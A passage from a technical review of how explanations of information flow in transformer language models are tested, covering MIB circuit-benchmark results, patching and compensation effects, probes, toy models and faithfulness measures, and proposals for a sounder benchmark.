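| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
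| Attribution patching, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Information flow routes did worse than attribution patching on CMD in all eleven combinations. They beat random scores in eight, but in two of those by only 0.02 or 0.03. They did slightly better on CPR, beating plain attribution patching on arithmetic in Llama (0.89 against 0.55) and narrowly on the names task in Qwen (0.31 against 0.26).

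On the known circuit, however, the routes scored 0.71, the same as the version of attribution patching that Mueller and colleagues rate best overall. Random scores averaged 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in this column mean little. Still, a method can apparently rank many of the right connections highly but produce circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour.

One reason for the poor CMD may be that information flow routes are computed without the counterfactual input. As with InterpBench's swaps, a method gets no credit in MIB for including a head that adds the same vector for both inputs, and the space such a head takes up in a small circuit counts against the method. The poor CMD is strong evidence against treating these routes as the circuit for a particular choice between words, but much weaker evidence that they misdescribe how the final vector was formed.

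MIB's circuits are also less detailed than a flow explanation because their connections link components, such as one head to another, without specifying token positions. A circuit could correctly include the name movers without showing that they read from "Mary". Including information flow routes in MIB required removing the token positions that make them explanations of flow between tokens.

The strangest result came from exact patching of single connections, which did very well on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the known circuit. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.72. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Neither point obviously explains why the reversed ranking would score better. This result is a reason not to treat exact patching as the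 ground truth for judging other methods.

### Later results on MIB

A shared task in 2025 brought in eight more methods from three teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, found no clear winner. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR overall, while discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples did especially well by CMD. On GPT-2's names task there was little left to gain, since the new methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 and attribution patching already had 0.03. (The tables describe all the results as coming from the private test set, but the figures for the older methods match those that MIB gives for the public one, so small differences between old and new methods are unreliable.)

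Among the new methods, Isolating Path Effects comes closest to testing a route claim, because it removes or replaces a whole path from input to output and leaves other paths through the same connections alone. Its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 on the names task, but 0.57 for Qwen on the same task and 0.54 for Llama on arithmetic, not far below random scores. The shared task's tables don't include information flow routes.

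*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher leaderboard score, averaging 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of components. At each step it picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the components outside the circuit with their counterfactual values, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. In Arora and colleagues' tests on MIB, the method also beat AttnLRP.

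If every circuit matched its model exactly, the CPR would be 1. The score of 5.6 is higher because some circuits favor the correct answer far more strongly than the full models do, so it doesn't mean that the method explains the models 5.6 times as well. Arora and colleagues point out this weakness themselves, and note that the CPR gives heavy weight to large circuits. They add a measure based on how often the circuit still favors the correct answer, which gives more weight to small circuits.

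Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared this method with their own, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components have a large effect when patched together. In a single untuned run, JuntaLearner had the better CMD on the public test set. It also scored better on necessity, the share of the preference lost when researchers patch the circuit and let the rest of the model respond. A third measure subtracts the damage the same patch does to other tasks. This matters for route claims because patching a head that every task relies on will also make the name disappear.

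*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) improves the gradient estimate. On a representative prompt for the names task, it found that attribution patching underestimated the effect of one important head by a factor of 4.4. Adding a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes, gave better CPR and CMD than two versions of attribution patching in five of the six settings tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores connections with relevance propagation rules, which replace the averaged gradients in MIB's code, and reports that they work well for connections between large components of Llama 3.1. This applies a test of internal connections to a close relative of LRP, although the test still ignores token positions.

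### The replacement changes the question

Replacing a head's output with zero, an average or a counterfactual value removes different parts of its contribution. Suppose a head adds 5 to the preference for "Mary" on the original input, 4 on the counterfactual input, and 2 on average over the dataset. Setting its output to zero lowers the preference by 5, using the average lowers it by 3, and using the counterfactual value lowers it by 1. All three numbers are correct, but each measures the head's contribution relative to a different baseline.

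Replacing activations with zeros can put a model in a state that it never reaches in normal use. Counterfactual activations do occur on some real input, though a mixture of activations from two inputs may not. Mueller and colleagues, citing work on circuit faithfulness by Miller and colleagues (2024), say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name rather than simply producing the correct name.

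They also tested attribution patching with several replacement values. On GPT-2's names task, scores based on counterfactual values gave a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for scores based on averages. They expected this because the evaluation itself uses counterfactual values. On the tiny model, the only one whose circuit they knew, averages did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for counterfactual values. A gap that small on a single model may be noise, but the large advantage of counterfactual values on GPT-2 did not carry over.

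MIB's counterfactual for the names task changes only the third name, as in the example with "Bob". Because of the causal mask, the activations at "Mary" and the other earlier positions are identical in both runs, so patching the value vector at "Mary" would change nothing. The name movers' output changes only because they attend differently. The test therefore detects the signal that redirects attention but can't detect that the name's content came from "Mary". Detecting that would require a counterfactual that also changes "Mary". MIB's dataset includes such inputs, but its circuit track doesn't use them for this task.

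Most flow methods hold attention fixed, so this version of the task mainly tests an effect they leave out. A method could trace "Mary" perfectly along the value path without improving its score.

### When later components compensate

Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the preference for "Mary", and a backup head adds nothing while the name mover is working. When researchers patch the name mover, the backup adds 2.5, so the preference falls by only 0.5. A decomposition of the original run would assign 3 to the name mover. Both results are right, because patching shows what the model would do without the name mover, while the decomposition shows what the name mover did. A test that used patching as its reference would still mark the decomposition as wrong.

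Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who observed that later layers can compensate when a layer is removed and named this the Hydra effect.

Later components can respond to a patch strongly enough to reverse the ranking of the components being patched. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2's name movers and their backups separately, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. They then held randomly chosen later components at their original values, so that those components could not respond to the patch, and averaged the results over many choices. With this change, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

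This correction is convincing partly because it gives the order that earlier research on the circuit suggested. Researchers couldn't check the result that way for a circuit nobody has studied. Holding later components fixed also creates combinations of activations that the model wouldn't produce by itself. Even so, the reversal shows that a low score from single-component patching is poor evidence that a component is idle.

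This problem affects whole circuits less in MIB's main test, because everything outside the circuit carries counterfactual values and can't compensate. The problem returns when researchers patch the circuit and leave everything else free to compensate, so a circuit that is enough to produce the answer can still appear unnecessary. Similarly, cutting the attention connection from "Mary" in only the name movers' layers leaves later backup heads able to read the name, while cutting it in every layer blocks them too.

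### Can a probe confirm the route?

A weaker check is to look for the transported information without changing anything inside the model. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the vector at the gap whether the missing word should be singular or plural. If a flow method shows that the gap draws heavily on the cue word in some layer, the probes should predict grammatical number more accurately there.

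The study measured how easily with a compression score:

$$\text{Compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}}$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (two), and MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. Random guessing gives a compression of 1, and higher values mean the vector encodes grammatical number more clearly. The researchers computed the rank correlation, across layers, between compression and the cue word's share of the flow scores. They used GlobEnc and ALTI without rollout here.

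| Method | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norm-based, 2020 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norm-based, 2021 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Value Zeroing did best, but BERT-base has only 12 layers, which gives 12 pairs of values to compare. With 12 pairs, rank correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.30, so Value Zeroing's lead over the 2020 norm-based method is not meaningful.

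The strongly negative results for gradient times input are also less damaging than they look. The paper explains that compression rises steadily with depth, while the gradient scores are highest near the input. Any score that falls steadily with depth would get a correlation close to −1, and a faithful gradient might well fall once the number information has reached the gap. An "explanation" that scored the cue word by layer number would get a correlation of almost 1 and easily beat Value Zeroing.

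The test would be fairer if it compared the scores with the increase in compression from one layer to the next, because Value Zeroing estimates what enters the gap in a given layer, while compression reflects everything that has arrived so far. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped in layer 4 (from 1.52 to 1.72) and layer 9 (from 2.03 to 2.45), and Value Zeroing gave the cue word more weight in those same layers. This match is better evidence than the correlation, although it covers only two jumps.

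A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In the A B A model, the unused tag that layer 1 writes at the last position encodes B. A probe there would decode the correct answer perfectly, one layer before the model copies it from the B position. Attention and residual connections carry a lot of information like this, whether or not later layers use it.

To test whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could replace only the part of the gap's vector that encodes grammatical number with its value from a plural sentence, then check whether the model switches from "is" to "are". MIB's second track uses this kind of test for variables such as the carried digit in an addition.

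However, finding the right part of the vector requires another learned tool, and a powerful one may add the variable rather than finding it in the model. In the shared task, two new methods of this kind correctly changed the continent that Llama associated with a city in 83 and 84 percent of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 75 percent for the best earlier method. Arad and colleagues caution that the more flexible of the two might find any feature, including some that aren't in the model, and they ask for further controls before anyone treats such gains as discoveries about the model.

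## Why do the tests rank the same methods differently?

Tests of flow explanations often disagree because they check different claims, but the choice of models and tasks also matters. The table shows the main results for five methods on encoders, from studies published between 2020 and 2023. The first five rows are rank correlations, and a dash means the study gives no figure for that method. Higher is better in every row except sufficiency.

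| Test | Model and task | Rollout | GlobEnc | ALTI | Value Zeroing | DecompX | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with blank-out | Six-layer model, verb number | 0.71 | – | – | – | – | Abnar and Zuidema |
| Agreement with blank-out | Pre-trained BERT, grammatical agreement | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* |
| Agreement with gradients | Six-layer model, verb number | 0.54 | – | – | – | – | Abnar and Zuidema |
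| Agreement with gradients | DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.13 | – | – | – | – | Abnar and Zuidema |
| Agreement with gradient times embedding | BERT, film reviews | −0.24 | 0.77 | – | – | – | Modarressi and colleagues |
| Comprehensiveness | BERT, film reviews | 0.074 | 0.174 | 0.317 | – | – | Ferrando and colleagues |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | BERT, film reviews | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.044 | – | – | Ferrando and colleagues |
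| AOPC, masking top tokens | BERT, film reviews | – | 0.307 | 0.416 | – | 0.627 | Modarressi and colleagues |
| Accuracy after retraining on the top 20% | BERT, film reviews | – | 72.36 | 88.30 | – | 92.20 | Modarressi and colleagues |

GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients (0.77) but not at all with blank-out scores (−0.01). Value Zeroing agreed best with blank-out scores but did poorly on the masking curves that Modarressi and colleagues plotted for RoBERTa. They show those curves only as graphs, so the table has no number for them.

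Some reversals seem to come from the models rather than the tests. The largest change in the table is rollout's fall from 0.71 to −0.10, but both figures measure agreement with blank-out on grammatical tasks. The models differed much more than the tests did. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small model for this one task, with vectors of 128 numbers, and showed it only the words before the verb. BERT-base has twice as many layers, had general pre-training and read the whole sentence.

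Rollout's agreement with gradients on film reviews changed sign, from 0.13 in Abnar and Zuidema's test to −0.24 in the test by Modarressi and colleagues. They say this could be because they used BERT instead of DistilBERT and multiplied the gradient by the embedding, whereas Abnar and Zuidema summed the gradient alone. Results can also reverse between decoders. On the same cue-word test by Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 but lost to it on Llama.

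Some orderings are stable. ALTI beat GlobEnc in all five rows that include both. On film reviews, the deletion test by Ferrando and colleagues and the masking test by Modarressi and colleagues ranked four methods in the same order: ALTI, Integrated Gradients, gradient times embedding and GlobEnc. The last two were almost level in the masking test.

The change of reference could by itself explain GlobEnc's reversal. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Value Zeroing agreed with blank-out better than any other method, including three gradient methods, so the gradient methods' average correlations with blank-out were at most 0.26 on pre-trained BERT and 0.31 on fine-tuned BERT. If gradients and blank-out correlate at 0.2 on some sentence, a method that correlates with the gradients at 0.77 could correlate with blank-out at anything from −0.47 to 0.78, so GlobEnc's two results would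 be compatible even on the same sentence. A lack of fine-tuning is an unlikely cause, because GlobEnc scored −0.09 on the fine-tuned model.

### An example in which only the test changes

Real comparisons rarely keep everything else equal, but a toy model can. Suppose a model reads three tokens and computes

$$f(a, b, c) = \min(1,\; a + b) + 0.1c$$

where each variable is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it is absent. Tokens $a$ and $b$ duplicate each other, like "great" and "amusing" in a film review, and $c$ makes a small contribution of its own. With all three present, the output is 1.1. Three methods explain it as follows:

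| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Proportional decomposition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Removing $a$ alone leaves min(1, 1) = 1, so blank-out gives $a$ a score of zero, and the same is true of $b$. Their gradients are also zero, because $a + b$ is 2, which is above the limit of 1, where a tiny change has no effect. The decomposition follows DecompX's rule for activation functions. The first term turns an input of 2 into an output of 1, so the slope is ½ and each token keeps half of its contribution.

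Blank-out and gradient-times-input rank $c$ first, while the decomposition ranks $a$ and $b$ first. The next table shows how far the output falls when each ranking determines which tokens to remove or keep.

| Test | $c$ ranked first | $a$ and $b$ ranked first | Ranking favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top token | 0.1 | 0 | $c$ first |
| Remove the top two tokens | 0.1 | 1.0 | $a$ and $b$ first |
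| Keep only the top token (a small fall is better) | 1.0 | 0.1 | $a$ and $b$ first |

We know exactly what this model computes, and both sets of scores are correct. The zeros describe what would happen if one token were removed. The halves divide up the output that the model produced, and together with the score for $c$ they add up to 1.1.

An agreement test would hide this. Blank-out and gradients correlate perfectly here, which could look like independent confirmation, while the decomposition's correlation with each of them is −1. A perturbation curve hides the disagreement when its values are averaged. The average fall after removing one, two and three tokens is 0.43 for the ranking with $c$ first and 0.70 for the other, which doesn't show that the ranking with $c$ first did better after one removal.

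Similar reversals occur in trained models when the removal method stays the same. Modarressi and colleagues tested this on MNLI and QNLI, two tasks with pairs of texts. Integrated Gradients beat ALTI when they masked the highest-ranked tokens first. ALTI was ahead when they masked the lowest-ranked tokens first, with an AOPC of 0.191 against 0.203 on MNLI and 0.121 against 0.127 on QNLI (lower is better in this test). ALTI therefore looks worse at finding the tokens that affect the prediction most, but slightly better at finding those that affect it least.

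The pattern is clearer in the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who tested two variants of Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient scores. For BERT on short film reviews, both Integrated Gradients variants beat all three simpler scores on comprehensiveness and lost to all three on sufficiency. The same happened on the verb-number task. But on Yelp reviews, and on film reviews with RoBERTa or DistilBERT, the Integrated Gradients variants won on both measures. Some of these gaps are only a few thousandths, so the direction matters more than the exact order. Still, whether the two measures conflict depends on the model and the data.

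### What differs between the tests

Tests differ in how many tokens they remove at once, what quantity they check, which comparison input they use, and how they treat signs, output classes and layers. These differences can change how the methods rank.

The most basic difference is between the content a token carried and its effect on the answer. GlobEnc and ALTI estimate how much of each token went into the final vector. Blank-out measures how the answer changes when a token is removed, which includes the effect of changes in the attention pattern. Tests that patch components can also pick up compensation by later components. A method could therefore trace content perfectly and still fail such a test. Information flow routes may be an example on decoders. In MIB, they did much better at finding a known circuit than at reproducing a model's behaviour.

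The comparison input matters even for a single-token test. In the toy model, suppose researchers replace a token with its opposite, −1, instead of a neutral 0. Replacing $a$ now gives min(1, −1 + 1) = 0, a fall of 1.0, and the three scores become 1, 1 and 0.2. Blank-out now ranks $a$ and $b$ first, as the decomposition does. The equivalent in a film review would be replacing "great" with "dreadful" instead of an unknown-word marker. Gradients compare the input with one that is almost identical. If $a$ and $b$ were each 0.4, their sum would be below the limit, so gradient times input would give them 0.4 each.

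To see the effect of sign, suppose the toy model has a fourth token that lowers the output by 0.3. Removing it raises the output, so an explanation that ranks this token first gets a comprehensiveness score of −0.3. A related measure, the prediction gap on important features, ignores the direction of the change and gives the same explanation 0.3, more than it would give for ranking $c$ first. An unsigned method such as Value Zeroing can be expected to do well only on measures that ignore direction, unless few tokens lower the output.

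Tests can also disagree about methods that ignore the output class. In an example from Modarressi and colleagues, BERT predicted that one sentence follows from another. GlobEnc and ALTI, which ignore the output class, highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX's scores suggest that these words mattered for a different class, contradiction, and not for the one BERT predicted. A test based on the predicted class therefore counts this highlighting as an error, while a test of what reached the final vector might not.

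How a method combines layers can affect its results as much as how it scores each layer. On film reviews, GlobEnc's scores for the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41 with gradients, and combining all the layers by rollout raised it to 0.77. For the 2020 norm-based scores, rollout raised the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.44. The choice of layer can also determine whether one method looks better than another. In the six-layer model, attention flow agreed much better with blank-out than rollout did at layer 3 (0.70 against 0.51), but by the last layer the two agreed with it equally well.

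Modarressi and colleagues came closest to testing rollout directly. They added the feed-forward network to GlobEnc and removed the classification head from DecompX, so that the two methods differed mainly in how they combined the layers. Keeping separate vectors instead of using rollout raised the AOPC from 0.533 to 0.591 on MNLI, from 0.354 to 0.380 on QNLI and from 0.406 to 0.435 on hate speech, but lowered it from 0.326 to 0.288 on SST-2. Rollout therefore loses useful information on most of these tasks, but replacing it doesn't always improve the result.

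### Three choices behind a measure of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues offer a common description of measures that compare a model's output on different inputs. To define such a measure, researchers choose which inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

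Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the original input and $s$ the model's score for the output being explained. The distribution $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, the rule $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table describes six of the eight measures.

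| Measure | Comparison inputs | Favourable result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations of the input | The scores predict the change in output | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input without a random set of tokens, always of the same size | Sets with higher total scores cause larger falls | Pearson correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the top-ranked tokens | A large fall | Mean |
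| Prediction gap, important features | Input with the top-ranked tokens perturbed | A large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Top-ranked tokens only | A small fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Input with all other tokens perturbed | A small change in either direction | Mean |

The agreement test with blank-out also fits this description. It is a version of faithfulness correlation that removes one token at a time and compares ranks instead of values. It misses duplicate words because it never removes $a$ and $b$ together. With sets of two tokens, some comparisons would remove both.

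Infidelity can rank the same methods differently when only the comparison inputs change. If researchers remove one token at a time in the toy model, the blank-out scores predict every fall exactly, while the decomposition has a mean squared error of 0.17. If they remove all three tokens together, the decomposition correctly predicts a fall of 1.1, while the blank-out scores predict a fall of 0.1, an error of 1.0.

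Of these measures, only infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the sizes of the scores. The others use only the order of the tokens or the set of tokens with the highest scores, so they don't measure whether a method's scores add up to the model's output. For example, DecompX's scores no longer add up to the output when its bias terms are removed, but its AOPC on SST-2 was slightly higher without them (0.635 against 0.627).

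Shanklin and colleagues constructed a function of four tokens to prove that measures can conflict on the same model and input. The full input scores 20, and removing token 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They compared three explanations, using the two top-ranked tokens from each to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Explanation | Scores for tokens 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
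|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. A has an infidelity of zero because its scores equal the falls in the model's score when each of the four tokens is removed individually. But the model scores only 1 on tokens 1 and 2 alone, so keeping just those two loses 19 points. Removing tokens 3 and 4 leaves the same two tokens, so the same 19-point fall counts against A on sufficiency and in favor of C on comprehensiveness.

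Adding a token never lowers the function's score, so the function isn't especially strange. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not that they are common. The gradient results on film reviews and verb number are better evidence that comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in practice.

### Is the definition incomplete, or are some measures poor?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might have filled in a shared but incomplete definition in different ways, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason. All their reconstructed measures test whether a claim about the model's outputs is correct, but the claim drawn from the explanation differs between measures. A list of scores could be read as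 a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the tokens, or only a selection of the most important ones. On this view, researchers should ask which claim matters for a particular use instead of looking for one correct measure.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and heavy use, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would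 lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

The effects of individual changes are more useful to an applicant who wants to fix the problem or check the records for an error. But those effects fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the toy model, because correcting just one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't recommend replacing one rule with the other. They conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking must explain why shares of responsibility should decide what the applicant is told.

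Other researchers are more critical of the measures themselves. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for image explanations and found that these measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. However, Ferrando and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues (2022) found comprehensiveness and sufficiency better than other well-known measures at scoring faithful explanations above random ones. They chose these two measures partly for this reason.

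Studies of disagreement between explanation methods can't settle why the tests rank those methods differently. Neely and colleagues found low correlations between methods on DistilBERT, and Krishna and colleagues (2022) documented the problem more widely in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cites both as reasons to doubt gradients as a reference. But when two methods disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be making different claims. The same is true when two measures of faithfulness disagree.

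Both views are right about some of the tests. Even though the definition of faithfulness is incomplete, a measure can be wrong under every reasonable reading of it. One example is the per-token accuracy in the agreement test by Arras and colleagues, which rewards a useless method for rating every token negative. A measure can also be sound for another purpose without measuring faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues compared explanations from ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that ALTI's explanations were more alike than those of the gradient methods. They present this as a test of robustness. It would not work as a test of faithfulness, because a method that always ranked the words from left to right would get a perfect score. The conditions that Shanklin and colleagues set for their framework rule out such a measure because it doesn't use the model's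 output.

Shanklin and colleagues' argument that researchers share a standard of accuracy is less convincing for flow explanations. Their framework covers only measures that compare outputs on different inputs, so the measures it reconstructs were bound to share that standard. They limit their conclusion to token scores and selected words, and they leave out tests that change the model, such as retraining. Claims about what content reached a vector, or what route it took, concern facts inside the model, which can differ between two models with identical outputs. For these claims, researchers disagree about which facts an explanation should match, and that is closer to a disagreement about what faithfulness means.

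The choice of replacement for a removed token is a borderline case, which Shanklin and colleagues leave open. Replacing "great" with "dreadful" tests something different from replacing it with an unknown word, so those two tests can disagree without either being wrong. But the two random replacements of each token in Jin and colleagues' test both tested the same claim, so the disagreement between them is measurement noise, which averaging over more replacements would reduce.

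## What would a sound benchmark for flow explanations require?

A better benchmark would need to avoid the problems of earlier comparisons, in which the claim was unclear, the reference was unreliable or the score rewarded something other than faithfulness. Researchers have published proposals for some of the requirements. Others, such as separate scores for value paths and attention-pattern effects, are inferences from these problems.

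### A stated claim and a matching ground truth

GlobEnc's scores agreed closely with gradients but not with blank-out. Neither result settles whether GlobEnc is faithful, because a list of scores doesn't specify a prediction. A benchmark should therefore require researchers to state each method's claim in advance. A claim about layer mixing might be that "key" contributes more than "cabinets" to the gap's vector in layer 2. A claim about input contribution might be that changing "key" to "keys" will lower the model's preference for "is" by 7. A claim about a route has to specify the positions and layers that the information passes through.

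*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition that makes such claims testable. It defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$. Its first condition, agreement, is that the scores predict the effects of these interventions within the tolerance. One way to write this is

$$|\hat{\Delta}_\omega - \Delta_\omega| \leq \xi \quad \text{for every } \omega \in \mathcal{I}$$

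where $\hat{\Delta}_\omega$ is the predicted effect of intervention $\omega$ and $\Delta_\omega$ is the measured one. In the invented agreement example, changing "key" to "keys" lowered the preference for "is" by 8. A prediction of 7 would pass with a tolerance of 1 and fail with a tolerance of 0.5. The other condition, validity, is that the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions create.

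The validity condition addresses the objection about unnatural inputs, but it would rule out many current tests because most decoders weren't trained on blanked-out tokens or zeroed activations. Swapping one ordinary word for another comes closest to meeting the condition. The definition also suits claims about effects better than claims about content. The claim that 40 percent of a vector came from "key" doesn't imply a particular result for any intervention, so a benchmark would have to check it against the value vectors.

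The ground truth has to come from the model under test. A grammatical label identifies the word a reader needs, and a solver's map identifies the tokens one algorithm needs, but a model can reach the same answer another way. Designers should therefore confirm by intervention that the model uses the labelled word or route. Gupta and colleagues did this for components, training their main models aiming for every swap on the validation data to have the expected result.

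The measurements also need to be independent of the methods being evaluated. For example, cutting attention after the softmax would be an unfair way to compare Value Zeroing with other methods.

### Which models and which kinds of influence?

Information flow routes ranked many of the right connections highly on a small constructed model, but on several natural models their circuits did little better than random circuits, or worse than them. A benchmark needs both kinds of model, because either kind alone would have missed one of these results. In constructed models the correct route is known, while natural models test whether a method can handle realistic normalisation and components that serve many tasks. The benchmark should report results for the two kinds separately, because an average could hide a failure on natural models.

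Both kinds should include decoders. The strong bias of rollout and attention flow towards early tokens comes from the causal mask, which encoders lack, so it won't appear in tests on encoders. Each natural model must also be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small correctly answered only 6 percent of multiple-choice questions whose answer was in the prompt, which leaves almost no successful behaviour to explain.

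To avoid penalising a method that correctly gives the first A in the A B A model no share of the copied content, a benchmark can measure value-path and attention-pattern effects separately. Let $Y(v, \alpha)$ be the output with value vectors $v$ and attention weights $\alpha$, and let $v'$ and $\alpha'$ be their values after a token swap:

$$E_{\text{value}} = Y(v, \alpha) - Y(v', \alpha), \qquad E_{\text{pattern}} = Y(v, \alpha) - Y(v, \alpha')$$

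Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.8, and the token's value vector would add 5 to the preference for the answer at full weight, so the token contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. After the swap, the weight is 0.2 and the vector would add 1 at full weight. Swapping only the value vector lowers the contribution by 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which is the value effect. Swapping only the weight lowers it by 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.0, which is the pattern effect. The two effects sum to 6.2, but swapping both lowers the contribution by 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8, because the effect of changing either the weight or the vector depends on the other. A benchmark should report both effects instead of dividing the total between them.

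With several layers, designers must also specify where they hold attention fixed, because a different attention pattern in layer 1 changes the value vectors in layer 2. Path patching can already separate the two effects, but neither InterpBench nor MIB scores them separately.

### Controls, uncertainty and hidden data

A benchmark needs random scores as a control, but they aren't enough, because a method biased towards early tokens could beat them wherever the decisive words come first. It should therefore also include explanations that are systematically wrong, such as a ranking of tokens by position or rarity, an explanation taken from another text, or one that identifies the right words but the wrong route through the model. If one of these scores as well as a serious method, the score isn't measuring faithfulness to the model's information flow.

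Some controls should exploit properties that a formula can guarantee. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods whose scores always add up to the change in output trivially pass a test of that property. Random numbers rescaled to add up to that change would pass it too.

Several of the earlier rankings depended on differences small enough to be noise. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) shows a useful way to report results, although it uses tabular data rather than text. It tests explanations on a set of models that predict about equally well. For Shapley-based explanations of house-price predictions, a rank-based faithfulness score averaged about 0.62 and ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models, compared with about zero for random scores. For wine quality, the average was only 0.29. A single average over both datasets would be 0.46 and would hide this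 difference. For some measures, the study also gives 95 percent bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result.

Language benchmarks should resample templates as well as sentences. A thousand sentences that differ only in the names they contain mostly repeat one test, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

Hidden test data would limit the advantage that developers get from choosing their own tests and settings. According to Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP each gave the best results in an earlier evaluation by researchers who had developed or adapted the method. Those evaluations compared different sets of methods, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they are a poor guide to which method is best. Arras and colleagues also computed the simple gradient score in two ways and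 reported only the better one. Choosing the version on separate data would have removed the small advantage this gave that baseline.

MIB's private test set for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A benchmark that uses constructed models would have to keep some of the models hidden and have the evaluators run the submitted code. New sentences alone wouldn't be enough, because the route is built into the model, and a developer who knows it can tune a method to find it.

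### How to test a measure

A measure of faithfulness can be wrong too, so it needs a test of its own. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed diagnosticity, the probability that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

The notation $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that measure $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. The review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" shows why such measures need testing, because two of them ranked the same four explanations differently. LIME's explanation came first on the number of top-ranked tokens that had to be removed to change the prediction, but last on sufficiency. An explanation based on deleting single words came last on the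 token count and first on sufficiency.

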